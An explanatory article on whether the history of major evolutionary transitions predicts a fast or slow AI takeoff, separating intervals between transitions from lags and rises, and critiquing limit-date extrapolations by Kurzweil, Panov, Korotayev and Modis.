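# What evolutionary transitions predict about the speed of AI takeoff

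## Background: major evolutionary transitions and AI takeoff

Major evolutionary transitions are the few events in the history of life that changed how living things store and pass on hereditary information, or that changed what counts as an individual. Examples include the origin of cells with a nucleus and the origin of human language. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the standard list in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat digital technology, or AI in particular, as the next entry on that list. They use the earlier entries as a reference class, a set of past cases from which to forecast a new one, to predict AI takeoff, the passage from AI that has a limited effect on the world to AI that transforms it. Some conclude that an abrupt shift is near, while others conclude that AI will take a long time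 to spread.

### What counts as a major transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why some lineages became more complex over time. Natural selection alone gives no reason to expect this. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years and are still bacteria, and Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, grants that one can still regard the Earth as a habitat dominated by prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus). Some of the rise in complexity could be drift. Nothing can be simpler than the simplest viable cell, so if complexity changes at random, it can only move away from that minimum, and the average rises. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed that a series of particular events may have caused the increase instead. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight they identified.

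| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicating molecules | Replicating molecules in compartments |
| 2 | Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
| 3 | RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme |
| 4 | Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) |
| 5 | Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| 6 | Protists (single-celled eukaryotes) | Animals, plants and fungi |
| 7 | Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproducing castes |
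| 8 | Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Two patterns recur in the list. In one, units that used to reproduce alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit, which biologists call a transition in individuality. For example, bacteria that once divided on their own became mitochondria, the parts of the eukaryotic cell that supply its energy, and now multiply only inside it. Members gain by joining if together they can do something that the same number could not do apart, usually because they divide the labor. But in every such merger, a member that copies itself faster at the expense of the others can wreck the group. Chromosomes are Szathmáry's clearest case of a solution. When genes are loose inside an early cell, the fastest copier crowds out the rest, but genes linked on a single string replicate together, so none can copy itself faster than the others.

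Evolutionary transitions can also change how information is stored and passed on. Early life probably used RNA both to store hereditary information and to speed up chemical reactions, and a molecule that has to do both jobs does neither very well. The genetic code divided these jobs between DNA, which stores the information, and proteins, which can take on a much wider range of shapes and functions because they do not have to copy themselves. According to Szathmáry, new inheritance systems tend to begin with "limited heredity", in which only a handful of types can pass from parent to offspring, and later reach "unlimited heredity", in which the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever live. A stretch of DNA only a hundred letters long has about 10^60 possible sequences. Language similarly expanded from a few signals to a practically unlimited range of sentences,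 which made cumulative culture possible.

Most of the entries involve some of both strands. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) calls the strands "Fusions" and "Information Leaps", and points out how much these two categories leave out. Photosynthesis changed the planet but is not on the list, because it created neither a new kind of individual nor a new way of passing on information. The biologist Nick Lane's rival list of evolution's ten great inventions does include photosynthesis, along with sight and death. Szathmáry admits that anyone can draw up a list, but what matters is how its items belong together. He argues that many of the transitions share the same features, though nobody claimed that every transition has all of them, and that the two strands correspond to two things any evolving population must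 do, multiply and inherit.

To keep the theory coherent, other biologists count only transitions in individuality, which excludes sex and language. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four transitions that are uncontroversial under this narrower definition: the first protocell (a simple compartment holding replicating molecules), the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity, and eusociality (as in ants and termites, which have sterile workers). Language, the transition that most resembles AI, is therefore among the disputed ones. Szathmáry keeps it, but concedes that human groups are too fluid to count as individuals in the way a beehive does.

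His 2015 revision lists seven transitions. He merged the origin of chromosomes with the origin of protocells, and the origin of sex with that of eukaryotic cells. He also made the origin of plastids, the bodies that carry out photosynthesis inside plant and algal cells, a separate transition. Finally, he added a category of "limited transitions", such as lichens, which have the usual features of a major transition but never diversified into a great many new forms.

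That last category matters for forecasting with the list. Szathmáry thinks the theory explains a good deal but predicts little, least of all quantities. He does say that a population is on its way to a transition when units that once reproduced independently begin to join and benefit from one another's functions, and something new appears in how they inherit. But he says only time can tell whether the transition will be major or limited, and he offers no rule for how long one should take or how soon the next should follow.

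### AI takeoff and its speed

In their popular account of the major transitions, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999) raised the possibility that the electronic storage and transmission of information is another such transition, already in progress. Writers on AI who took up the comparison also asked how long takeoff will last once it begins.

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats the speed of AI takeoff and its starting date as related but distinct questions. Forecasts of the starting date are called AI timelines. Someone who expects takeoff to start in 2028 and last forty years has short timelines and expects a slow takeoff, while someone who expects it to start in 2060 and finish in a month has long timelines and expects a fast one. Evidence about either quantity may be of little use in estimating the other.

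In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes his classes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. To apply these classes, one has to know when a takeoff starts and ends, but AI Impacts finds that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

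Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed classifying takeoff as slow or fast by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the first one-year doubling occurs without an earlier four-year doubling. At 3% annual growth, roughly the recent world rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

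Christiano and Bostrom mean different things by "slow". Suppose that output doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one, with each later doubling also taking half as long as the one before. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. But the doubling times can never total more than sixteen years, and something, such as a shortage of energy or materials, would have to break the pattern before then. Bostrom's scheme would make this a moderate takeoff, or at most a borderline slow one. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires AI, or something else, to lift growth far above anything on record several years before the most dramatic phase, so it does not mean that AI matters later. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his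 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he gives a fast one about one chance in three.

A fast takeoff is not necessarily discontinuous, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A takeoff is continuous if AI's abilities follow a path that one could have extrapolated from earlier progress, and discontinuous if they jump well off that path. *Takeoff* compares continuity to a measure of surprise. The series of halving doubling times above is fast by any everyday standard but still continuous, because each step follows from the last. A slow takeoff can be discontinuous if long stretches of modest progress separate a few sudden breakthroughs. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power, while computer processors improved along a fairly smooth curve. Jumps like the one in explosive power have been rare, which some researchers take as a reason to expect a continuous takeoff.

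### Two forecasts from the same history

People who expect an abrupt takeoff start from the dates of the transitions. On the usual dating, the early ones are hundreds of millions of years apart or more, and the late ones follow each other much faster. They explain this pattern by arguing that each new way of storing and passing on information speeds up the evolution that depends on it. A useful gene spreads over many generations, as its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, whereas a useful idea can spread through a population within a lifetime, because people learn from others besides their parents. Engineers can copy software in seconds and rewrite it on purpose instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. If every transition shortens the wait for the next, the one after language should come very soon by geological standards and proceed at the speed of its medium, which is most obviously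 digital technology. On this view, it is a mistake to count on having decades to adjust, just as it would have been a mistake to conclude from life before humans that nothing important happens in less than a million years.

The opposite forecast rests on what happened after each transition began. A new kind of organism or information system starts out rare and crude, among older kinds that work well. The older kinds mostly persist. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, stresses that simpler and more complex levels of organization come to coexist. Eukaryotes are the usual example. According to Robin and colleagues, they remained minor members of bacterial ecosystems for about a billion years. Robin and colleagues were writing about ecosystems, not AI takeoff, but they give a general reason for such delays. The first benefits of a new information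 system may be small, as they must have been for the first animals that could learn, and a transition often needs further innovations or a change in the environment, such as more oxygen in the air, before it has large effects. By this reasoning, today's AI systems, however capable, are the beginning of a transition whose larger effects still depend on changes in machinery, energy supply, and how firms and governments work. Takeoff would then belong in the slowest of Bostrom's classes, with decades or centuries between the first capable systems and a world that runs on them.

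## Four durations that the pace of a transition can mean

People who expect an abrupt takeoff measure the time from the start of one transition to the start of the next, while people who expect a slow takeoff measure how long each transition took to have large effects once it started. Transitions could start closer and closer together and still take just as long to have large effects, so both groups can be right about the past, and possibly about AI too.

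### Interval, assembly time, lag and rise

Four dates mark the course of a transition. Assembly begins (B) when the parts of the new kind of organism or information system start to come together. The onset (O) is the first appearance of the new kind itself. At some later date it starts to spread rapidly (S), and eventually it reaches dominance (D), when it accounts for a large share of biomass, energy use, information or economic output. Four durations follow from these dates:

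- The assembly time, A = O − B, is the time it takes to put the new kind together.
- The lag, L = S − O, is the time from its first appearance to the start of rapid spread.
- The rise, R = D − S, is the time from the start of rapid spread to dominance.
- The interval, I, is the time from the onset of one transition to the onset of the next.

```
assembly                      rapid
begins          onset         spread        dominance
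   |------ A ------|------ L ------|------ R ------|
                   |-------- I --------|
                                    onset of the
                                    next transition
```

The time to dominance is the lag plus the rise, L + R. The interval does not depend on that sum, because the next transition can begin before the current one has spread or long afterward.

The onset can be hard to identify when the new kind has several parts. Robin and colleagues argue that the eukaryotic cell required at least three separate events, which produced its mitochondria, nucleus and paired chromosomes. Nobody knows which came first, and biologists have found no species left over from a stage with only one or two of these features. Robin and colleagues suggest that each change may have been of little use alone and survived only because the others soon followed. That would make the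 assembly time short, but the evidence does not show how short.

Nautilus' *Where Does Novelty Come From* describes how the paleontologist Douglas Erwin separates onset from spread. He calls the appearance of something new "novelty" and its later success "innovation." Grasses, for example, existed long before they covered the continents. Economic historians similarly separate an invention from its wide use.

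Wainwright and Price (2016) point out that a useful change in an animal's body does not guarantee that its lineage will diversify. Diversification may have to wait for a change in climate, the loss of a competitor or some further change in the body, and this lag may never end. A list of past lags that includes only successful innovations therefore leaves out those that never led to diversification. If an innovation has not yet spread, the time since its onset is only a minimum for its lag.

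A lag can also appear because people notice growth late. Suppose a new organism begins as one millionth of all biomass and doubles at a constant rate. It needs about 13 doublings to reach 1%, but fewer than six more to reach half. Someone who notices it only at 1% will record a lag more than twice as long as the rise, and may look for a cause that ended the lag, even though the growth rate never changed.

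Whether digital information is dominant depends on what one measures. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, estimate that less than 1% of the information people store with technology was digital in the mid-1980s, and more than 99% some thirty years later. By that measure, digital storage became dominant about a decade ago, after a lag of a little under forty years, counted from the first stored-program computers, and a rise of about thirty. They also compare digital storage, which came to about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, with all the DNA on Earth, which holds the equivalent of about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They estimate that digital storage would take about 110 years to catch up if it kept growing by 30–38% a year. That estimate matches growth of 38%, and at 30% it would take about 135 years, so by this measure digital storage would not become dominant until the next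 century.

### Why both forecasts can be true

Suppose that three innovations begin in years 0, 100 and 110, and that each takes 300 years to dominate. They dominate in years 300, 400 and 410. The interval between successive innovations shrinks from 100 years to 10, but the time each takes to dominate stays the same.

In year 110, someone who expects the interval to shrink tenfold again will predict a fourth onset in year 111. Someone who has studied how innovations spread will predict that none of these will dominate for another 190 years. Both predictions can come true. If the interval kept shrinking tenfold forever, an unlimited number of innovations would begin before year 112, but the first of them to dominate would still not do so until year 300.

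Dating each innovation by when it became dominant gives the same acceleration, because those dates are also 100 years apart and then 10. A historian who knew only those dates might wrongly conclude that innovations were spreading faster.

A long time to dominance can include an abrupt rise. If the 300 years consisted of a 290-year lag and a 10-year rise, the world would barely change for almost three centuries and then change completely within a decade. The change would be gradual throughout if the lag were 10 years and the rise 290.

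Published comparisons sometimes mix these durations. Gillings and colleagues support their claim of unprecedented speed with a list of ever shorter times: writing came 100,000 years after language, the printing press came 4,500 years after writing, and the digitization of stored information took less than 30 years. The figures for writing and printing are intervals, but the figure for digitization is a rise. The next interval in the series would be the time from the printing press to the stored-program computer, which is about 500 years. The interval still shrinks, but about ninefold instead of 150-fold.

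Predicting a fast takeoff from shrinking intervals requires assuming that whatever brings transitions closer together also makes them spread faster, and predicting a slow one from past lags requires assuming that whatever delayed earlier transitions will also delay AI. Without these assumptions, the forecasts based on intervals and lags don't conflict.

### Which duration bears on AI takeoff

The interval is relevant to AI timelines. Adding the expected interval to the date the last transition began gives an estimate of when the next will begin, but not of how long AI will then take to transform the world. The rise is directly relevant to takeoff speed.

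The lag can count as part of takeoff or as time before it, depending on when we say takeoff starts. Suppose the onset of the AI transition was in 2020, the lag will last 20 years and the rise will last five. People who agree on all of this can still classify the takeoff differently. Measured from the onset, takeoff began in 2020 and will last 25 years, which is slow in Bostrom's classification. It is moderate if we measure from when AI begins to spread rapidly, because it then starts in 2040 and lasts five years.

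Christiano's definition depends almost entirely on the rise, as measured by economic output. AI can cause neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling until it has spread widely, so a lag of a century would delay both without changing which comes first. Evidence that transitions have long lags therefore suggests that takeoff will be late, but arguing that it will be slow in his sense would require evidence that the rise is gradual.

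Assembly time is only indirectly relevant to takeoff speed. It matters because people disagree about whether AI is fully assembled yet, so the same decades can be counted as assembly time or as lag.

### When the AI transition began

The earliest candidate for the onset is the first stored-program computer, which ran in Manchester in 1948 and kept its instructions in the same memory as its data. This date fits the view that the new element in the transition is digital information itself, which machines can copy almost without error. Gillings and colleagues take this view and argue that the transition is already under way.

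Others choose the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the history of AI into five eras and ends the one built on statistical methods in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at recognizing images. But it ends an era when a new approach pushes the old one into second place, which is a sign that the new approach has spread. It also dates the revival of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to 1986. So 2012 looks more like the end of a 26-year lag for neural networks than their onset.

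Large language models are the most recent candidate. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) ranks the current AI revolution with the origins of life and language, on the grounds that the most complex kinds of information processing no longer happen only in human brains. Computers had stored and copied information for decades before they could work with text, images and sound in a single system. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* offers two dates for this candidate: June 2020, when GPT-3 showed what larger models could do, and November 2022, when ChatGPT brought them to the mass market. The first date is closer to an onset, since ChatGPT mainly spread a technology that already existed.

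People who count only transitions in individuality think that the onset has not happened yet. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, observes that companies retrain language models and keep the improvements, but that the models persist "without independent reproduction". He considers three routes by which AI might contribute to a new kind of individual:

- AI systems that do not reproduce could shape which humans thrive. This could go on indefinitely without producing a new individual, because the combination of human and AI would not reproduce as a unit.
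- AI systems could begin to reproduce and evolve on their own, and then enter a partnership with humans like the one that produced the eukaryotic cell.
- AI could become part of how humans develop, and pass from parents to children along with everything else they inherit.

Current language models broadly fit the route without reproduction, so on this view there is no onset to date.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, also place the onset in the future, arguing that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close such systems are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against a serious threat. That may be a good reason to act early, but it does not show that the onset is near.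 The onset may also be hard to recognize. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators still need a repeatable way to tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

If AI has not yet begun its rise, its lag has already run for as long as the table shows.

| Onset | Date | Lag so far, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1948 | 78 years |
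| Deep learning | 2012 | 14 years |
| Large language models | June 2020 (GPT-3) | 6 years |
| Self-reproducing AI | Not yet | None |

If AI has begun to spread rapidly, part of each figure belongs to the rise instead.

The choice among these starting dates matters a lot if lags now last decades. A 100-year lag would end in 2048 if it began with the computer, in 2112 if it began with deep learning, and in 2120 if it began with GPT-3. If the lag lasted millions of years, as some did in the history of life, the choice would make no practical difference. Hardly anyone expects AI to take that long, so people who predict a slow spread first have to say how much shorter the lag should be for a technology, and then when it started.

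Taking the computer as the start of the transition weakens both forecasts. The transition that was supposed to follow soon after language and writing has then already begun, so the shrinking intervals give no reason to expect another abrupt change in the next few years, unless AI counts as a separate transition. And even if past transitions spread slowly, AI could still transform the world soon, because computers have had most of a century to spread and the long lag may be nearly over.

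If the predicted transition began with deep learning or large language models, it has only just arrived. Shrinking intervals between transitions might then explain why it came so soon after the computer, but not how fast it will spread. The case for a long wait is much stronger than if the transition began with the computer, because only 14 years of the lag have passed since deep learning, or six since large language models.

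If the onset is a self-reproducing system, shrinking intervals can still give reason to expect it soon. The years since 1948 then count as assembly time, and the whole lag is still to come. But AI does not have to reproduce itself to do most of the world's work. Companies could build and copy systems that transform the economy while humans still control every copy. Takeoff could then end before the transition begins, and the lags of past transitions would not limit its speed.

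## The argument from shrinking intervals

People who infer an abrupt AI takeoff from the pace of past transitions seldom write out the whole argument. In full, it goes like this:

1. The great events of biological and cultural history form one series.
2. The interval from each event to the next shrinks by a roughly constant factor.
3. This trend will continue for at least one more event.
4. AI is the next event in the series.
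5. Therefore, the onset of the AI transition is near.
6. The time a transition takes is proportional to the interval before it.
7. Therefore, the AI transition will be abrupt.

The first four statements concern only when transitions begin. Concluding that the next transition will be abrupt, and not just soon, requires statement 6, the scaling premise, which writers often leave out. The usual vocabulary makes the missing premise easy to overlook. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calls the number of transitions per year the "macrodevelopment rate". This rate measures only how often transitions begin, though its name suggests that the transitions themselves are getting faster. The lists used to calculate such rates mostly give a single date for each event, so they can't show how long the events took.

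The way transitions build on each other does not establish the scaling premise. Gillings and colleagues observe that each transition depends on the activity of the replicators before it. If a new way of storing information had to spread widely before the next could begin, transitions that begin closer together would also have to spread faster. But the next transition can begin sooner than that. Most Europeans could not read when Gutenberg began printing, thousands of years after the invention of writing. Even if each transition did have to wait for the last to spread, the limit on AI's spread would come from the interval between its onset and the next transition, and nobody knows how long that will be.

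### The limit date

Gillings and colleagues give a short version of the series, which starts with the switch from RNA to DNA.

| From | To | Interval in years | Ratio to the interval before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Eukaryotes | 1 billion | |
| Eukaryotes | Animals with a nervous system | 2 billion | 2 |
| Nervous systems | Language | 500 million | 0.25 |
| Language | Writing | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
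| Writing | Printing press | 4,500 | 0.045 |

The second interval is twice as long as the first, so the intervals start shrinking only with the third. They also shrink by very different factors. The wait for language was 5,000 times as long as the wait for writing, which was only 22 times as long as the wait for printing.

The table omits their last figure, less than 30 years for digitization, because it measures how long a rise took, not the interval between two events. One can instead extend the series by measuring from the printing press, in about 1450, to the mid-1980s, when digital storage began to spread rapidly. This interval is 535 years, about 0.12 times the previous one.

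If intervals really did shrink by a constant factor, the series would end on a definite date. Suppose that the last interval lasted D years and ended in year t, and that each interval is r times as long as the one before, with r less than 1. The next event comes D·r years after t, the one after that comes D·r² years later, and so on forever. These waits add up to a finite total, so the events can never get past the year

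t + D·r + D·r² + D·r³ + … = t + D·r/(1 − r)

With D = 535 and t = 1985, the result depends on which ratio one expects to continue. The ratio for the printing press, 0.045, puts the limit 25 years later, in about 2010. The ratio for digital storage, 535/4,500 or about 0.119, puts it 72 years later, in about 2057. Most of that time passes before the next event, which would come in 2009 with the smaller ratio and in 2049 with the larger.

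The limit also depends on the starting date. If we start from the stored-program computer of 1948 instead of the mid-1980s, the last interval is 498 years and its ratio to the one before is 0.111. The limit then falls in about 2010, or in about 1971 if we use the ratio for the printing press. Reasonable choices applied to the same handful of events therefore put the limit anywhere from 1971 to 2057.

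The trend must break by the date of the limit, because an unlimited number of transitions cannot begin before then. Nothing in particular has to happen on the date itself. Anyone who uses the trend to forecast AI has to assume that it will hold until AI arrives, even though it is certain to break soon afterward.

Combined with the scaling premise, these dates imply a takeoff speed. Digitization took about 30 years to spread, which is 6% of the 535-year interval before it. With the larger ratio, the next interval would be 64 years, so the next transition would spread in 6% of that, or just under four years. If new information systems instead always take about 30 years to spread, a transition that begins in 2049 would not dominate until about 2079. Both calculations use the same onset dates, and one measured spread is not enough to choose between them.

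### Longer lists of milestones

Other writers fit a curve to a longer list of events instead of relying on two or three intervals. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to Korotayev, Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened. One of the charts uses a list of 27 milestones by the physicist Theodore Modis, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way, ten billion years ago, through flowering plants, stone tools and agriculture to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil expected the Singularity, an enormous acceleration of technology, in about 2045, though according to Korotayev he never calculated a limit from the chart.

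Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential. An exponential rate multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it keeps growing but is finite on every date. An exponential trend therefore has no limit date at all. Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits Modis's list much better:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The hyperbola's divisor reaches zero in 2029, where its rate becomes infinite. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reports that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data, and the exponential for only 28%.

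By this equation, each interval lasts about half the time remaining until 2029. Milestones occur roughly once every thousand years when that limit is 2,000 years away, and roughly once a century when it is 200 years away. Each interval is therefore about half as long as the one before, so the series again shrinks by a constant factor, with r close to 0.5.

Another physicist compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, treats the history of life and of civilization as one continuous process, with 19 turning points. They include the origin of life, the rise of oxygen in the air, the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, the first cities, the start of the Middle Ages and the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. He fits them with the formula

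tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of the nth event, T is the whole period of about four billion years, and t* is the limit. Each interval is α times shorter than the one before, so α is 1/r. The best fit has α = 2.67 ± 0.15, so r is about 0.37, and it puts the limit in 2004, give or take 15 years.

Even 2019, the latest year in that range, has passed. If Panov's fit is right, the trend has already ended and cannot forecast a future transition. But Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to Panov's list and got 2027, so changing the method moved the limit by 23 years, from the past into the future.

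Panov concedes that there is no exact method for choosing the events, and warns against using the formula for serious predictions about the far future or the distant past. As a hypothesis, he still extends the trend one step back from the origin of life, which implies that the chemistry leading to the first organisms took five to seven billion years. The evidence he cites suggests that it took less than 0.2 billion years on Earth. Panov proposes that the chemistry began on older planets and that life reached Earth from space. A simpler explanation is that the trend does not extend beyond the events he chose. Forecasting AI's onset also requires extending the trend one step beyond those events, but forward.

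Few of the events on Panov's list, or on Modis's, are major evolutionary transitions. The spread of the reptiles, the first apes and the fall of Rome, all on Panov's list, changed neither how living things pass on hereditary information nor what counts as an individual. The most precise limit dates therefore come from series mostly of other kinds of events, and anyone who applies those dates to major transitions has to explain why all these events should follow one law. Panov cites the economist Graeme Snooks, who argues that the outputs of each stage of biological or technological change become the inputs of the next. That could explain why change speeds up, but as Panov acknowledges, it is not a quantitative theory, so it does not explain why the intervals should shrink by a constant factor.

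Korotayev has many complaints about how both men chose and dated their events, but he changed his mind because their lists led to almost the same equation, even though they used no common sources and their events hardly match between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. The lists could still share a bias, since historians know far more about recent events than about distant ones.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now uses a shorter list of milestones, which starts with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago and ends with AI, the fourteenth milestone, which he dates to 2023. The intervals fall from 400,000 years at the start to 28 years between the Internet and AI. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity he assigns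 to each milestone is therefore inversely proportional to the interval that follows it. His curve of rising complexity is calculated from these intervals, so it is not an independent measurement.

A bell-shaped curve that peaks between the Internet and AI fits the first 13 values well. But all 13 values lie before the peak, so the decline after it is an extrapolation. The main hint of a decline in the dates is that the intervals stopped shrinking for one step, with 46 years from modern physics to nuclear energy and another 46 from nuclear energy to the Internet.

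### What happens at the limit

Kurzweil expected technology to accelerate enormously. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a "polyfurcation", a point from which history could branch in several directions, near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that the calculations Nazaretyan relies on do not support that date, since Panov calculated a limit of 2004 and Kurzweil had not calculated a limit.

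Korotayev also reports earlier attempts to calculate the limit. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated two limits for human history, 1921 and 2025. In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko used a list of evolutionary events to calculate a limit of 1981, and argued that evolution had been slowing since then. Most of the recent authors also interpret the limit as a turning point.

| Author | Limit or turning point | What happens there |
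|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | About 2045 | Technology accelerates enormously |
| Nazaretyan | About 2050 | History can branch in several directions |
| Panov | 2004 ± 15 years | A four-billion-year cycle nears its end |
| Grinchenko | 1981 | Evolution begins to slow |
| Korotayev | 2027 or 2029 | Acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, which has already begun |
| Modis | About now | Milestones after AI add less and less |

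Korotayev bases his reading on world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola since the year 1, and that the curve would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before that date, and has been moving toward a plateau. Korotayev thinks the hyperbola for milestones will fail in the same way.

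He also argues that the two curves have a common cause. More people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that in the human part of Panov's list, population grew about 2.8-fold from each event to the next, while the intervals shrank by a similar factor. If a growing number of inventors drove the acceleration, it should fade as population growth slows. This reason to expect a slowdown is much weaker if AI systems can do the work of inventors, because the number of inventors would no longer depend on the number of people.

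David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, expects change to slow for other reasons, including costlier energy, limited natural resources and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. He does not expect it to stop. If discoveries follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, half of them are still to come when the curve is steepest.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that all natural growth that looks exponential follows an S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart early on. American oil production up to 1951, for example, fits both about equally well. Modis calculates that when an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it. So once the difference is clear, the quantity can increase only about sevenfold before reaching the ceiling. He wrote that if the exponential trend in milestones continued, 2025 would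 bring more of them than the whole twentieth century, but his latest list has none in that year.

Predicting where an S-curve will level off is much harder. In the same chapter, Modis wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but it has since risen far above that.

Modis's forecasts of the next milestone have also missed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reviews the forecasts he published in 2002. An exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. By the limit formula, the intervals of seven and then three years between those dates imply that the series would have ended in about 2020. His S-curve put the next milestone at about 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis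 (2025) counts AI as a milestone already reached and expects the next in 2050–2052. If AI arrived in 2023, the date in his latest list, it came about ten years before the S-curve's date and fifteen years after the exponential trend's first date.

The slowdown that Modis predicts would mostly affect milestones after AI. He expects the next one about 27 years after AI, close to the 28 years between the Internet and AI, and only later ones to be further apart. The scaling premise ties the length of a transition to the interval before it, so someone who accepts both that premise and Modis's curve could still expect an abrupt AI takeoff, followed by a long wait for the next transition.

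## Whether the intervals really shrink

Modis and Panov disagree about what happens at the limit date, but both assume the intervals between transitions have shrunk by a roughly constant factor for billions of years. More than half of the events on their lists date from the last five million years, and many are inventions. The lists could therefore show a strong acceleration even if biological transitions never sped up.

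### Biological transitions alone

*Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), a blog post the economist Robin Hanson wrote while debating Yudkowsky about what speeds up growth, lists the five main events in the fossil record.

| Event | Billion years ago | Billion years to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Thread-like prokaryotes | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | 0.7 |
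| Sexual eukaryotes (uncertain) | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Animals | 0.6 | |

The second interval is more than five times as long as the first, so the intervals do not shrink steadily. If we add language as the next event, the last interval is 0.6 billion years, slightly longer than the one before. But this result depends heavily on including thread-like prokaryotes, which are not a major transition. Without them, the intervals are 2.0, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years, which do shrink.

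The four transitions that nobody disputes, from the protocell to eusociality, avoid that problem. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) dates the early ones from the least controversial fossils. It puts the origin of life at least 3.4 billion years ago. For eukaryotes it gives two dates, at least 1.63 billion years ago for the oldest fossils of any eukaryote and at least 1.03 billion for the oldest that clearly belong to the group alive today. Multicellularity evolved many times, so it could be dated to about 0.6 billion years ago, for animals, or about 1.05 billion, for red algae. Termites, probably the first eusocial insects, appeared roughly 0.15 billion years ago.

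| Dates used | Life to eukaryotes | Eukaryotes to multicellularity | Multicellularity to eusociality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest eukaryotes, animals | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Oldest modern eukaryotes, animals | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Oldest eukaryotes, red algae | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the first set of dates, each interval is about half as long as the one before, which roughly fits Korotayev's hyperbola. With the other two sets, the last interval is longer than the middle one. Even the first result is weak evidence, because three intervals in random order will shrink steadily one time in six. The dates are also too uncertain to settle the matter. According to Mills and colleagues, the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the oldest eukaryote fossils. That uncertainty is as large as some of the intervals.

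Even if the first set of dates is right, and it is the most favorable to the premise, the intervals do not shrink by a constant factor from biology through to culture. The biological intervals shrink two- or threefold at each step. The one from termites to language, for example, is about 0.15 billion years, a third of the one before. The next interval, from language to writing, is only 100,000 years, a 1,500-fold drop.

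### Choosing the events

Modis and Panov fill in that 1,500-fold drop with extra events. From 55 million years ago onward, all of Modis's biological milestones concern the ancestors and relatives of humans: the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutan, the split from chimpanzees. Any list like this tends to bunch up toward the present. Humans belong to a series of ever narrower groups, each younger than the one containing it, and we have named more of the recent ones because our own ancestry interests us. A similar list for cows would not show whether evolution as a whole was speeding up.

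In the cultural part of the series, a single extra event can move the limit date a long way. Gillings and colleagues go from writing to the printing press to digital storage. The electric telegraph has a good claim to a place between the last two, since it let people send messages faster than anyone could carry them. Suppose that someone in the 1840s had added it to the list and dated it to 1840. The interval since the printing press is then 390 years, which is 0.087 times the 4,500 years before it. The limit formula gives

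1840 + 390 × 0.087 / (1 − 0.087) ≈ 1877

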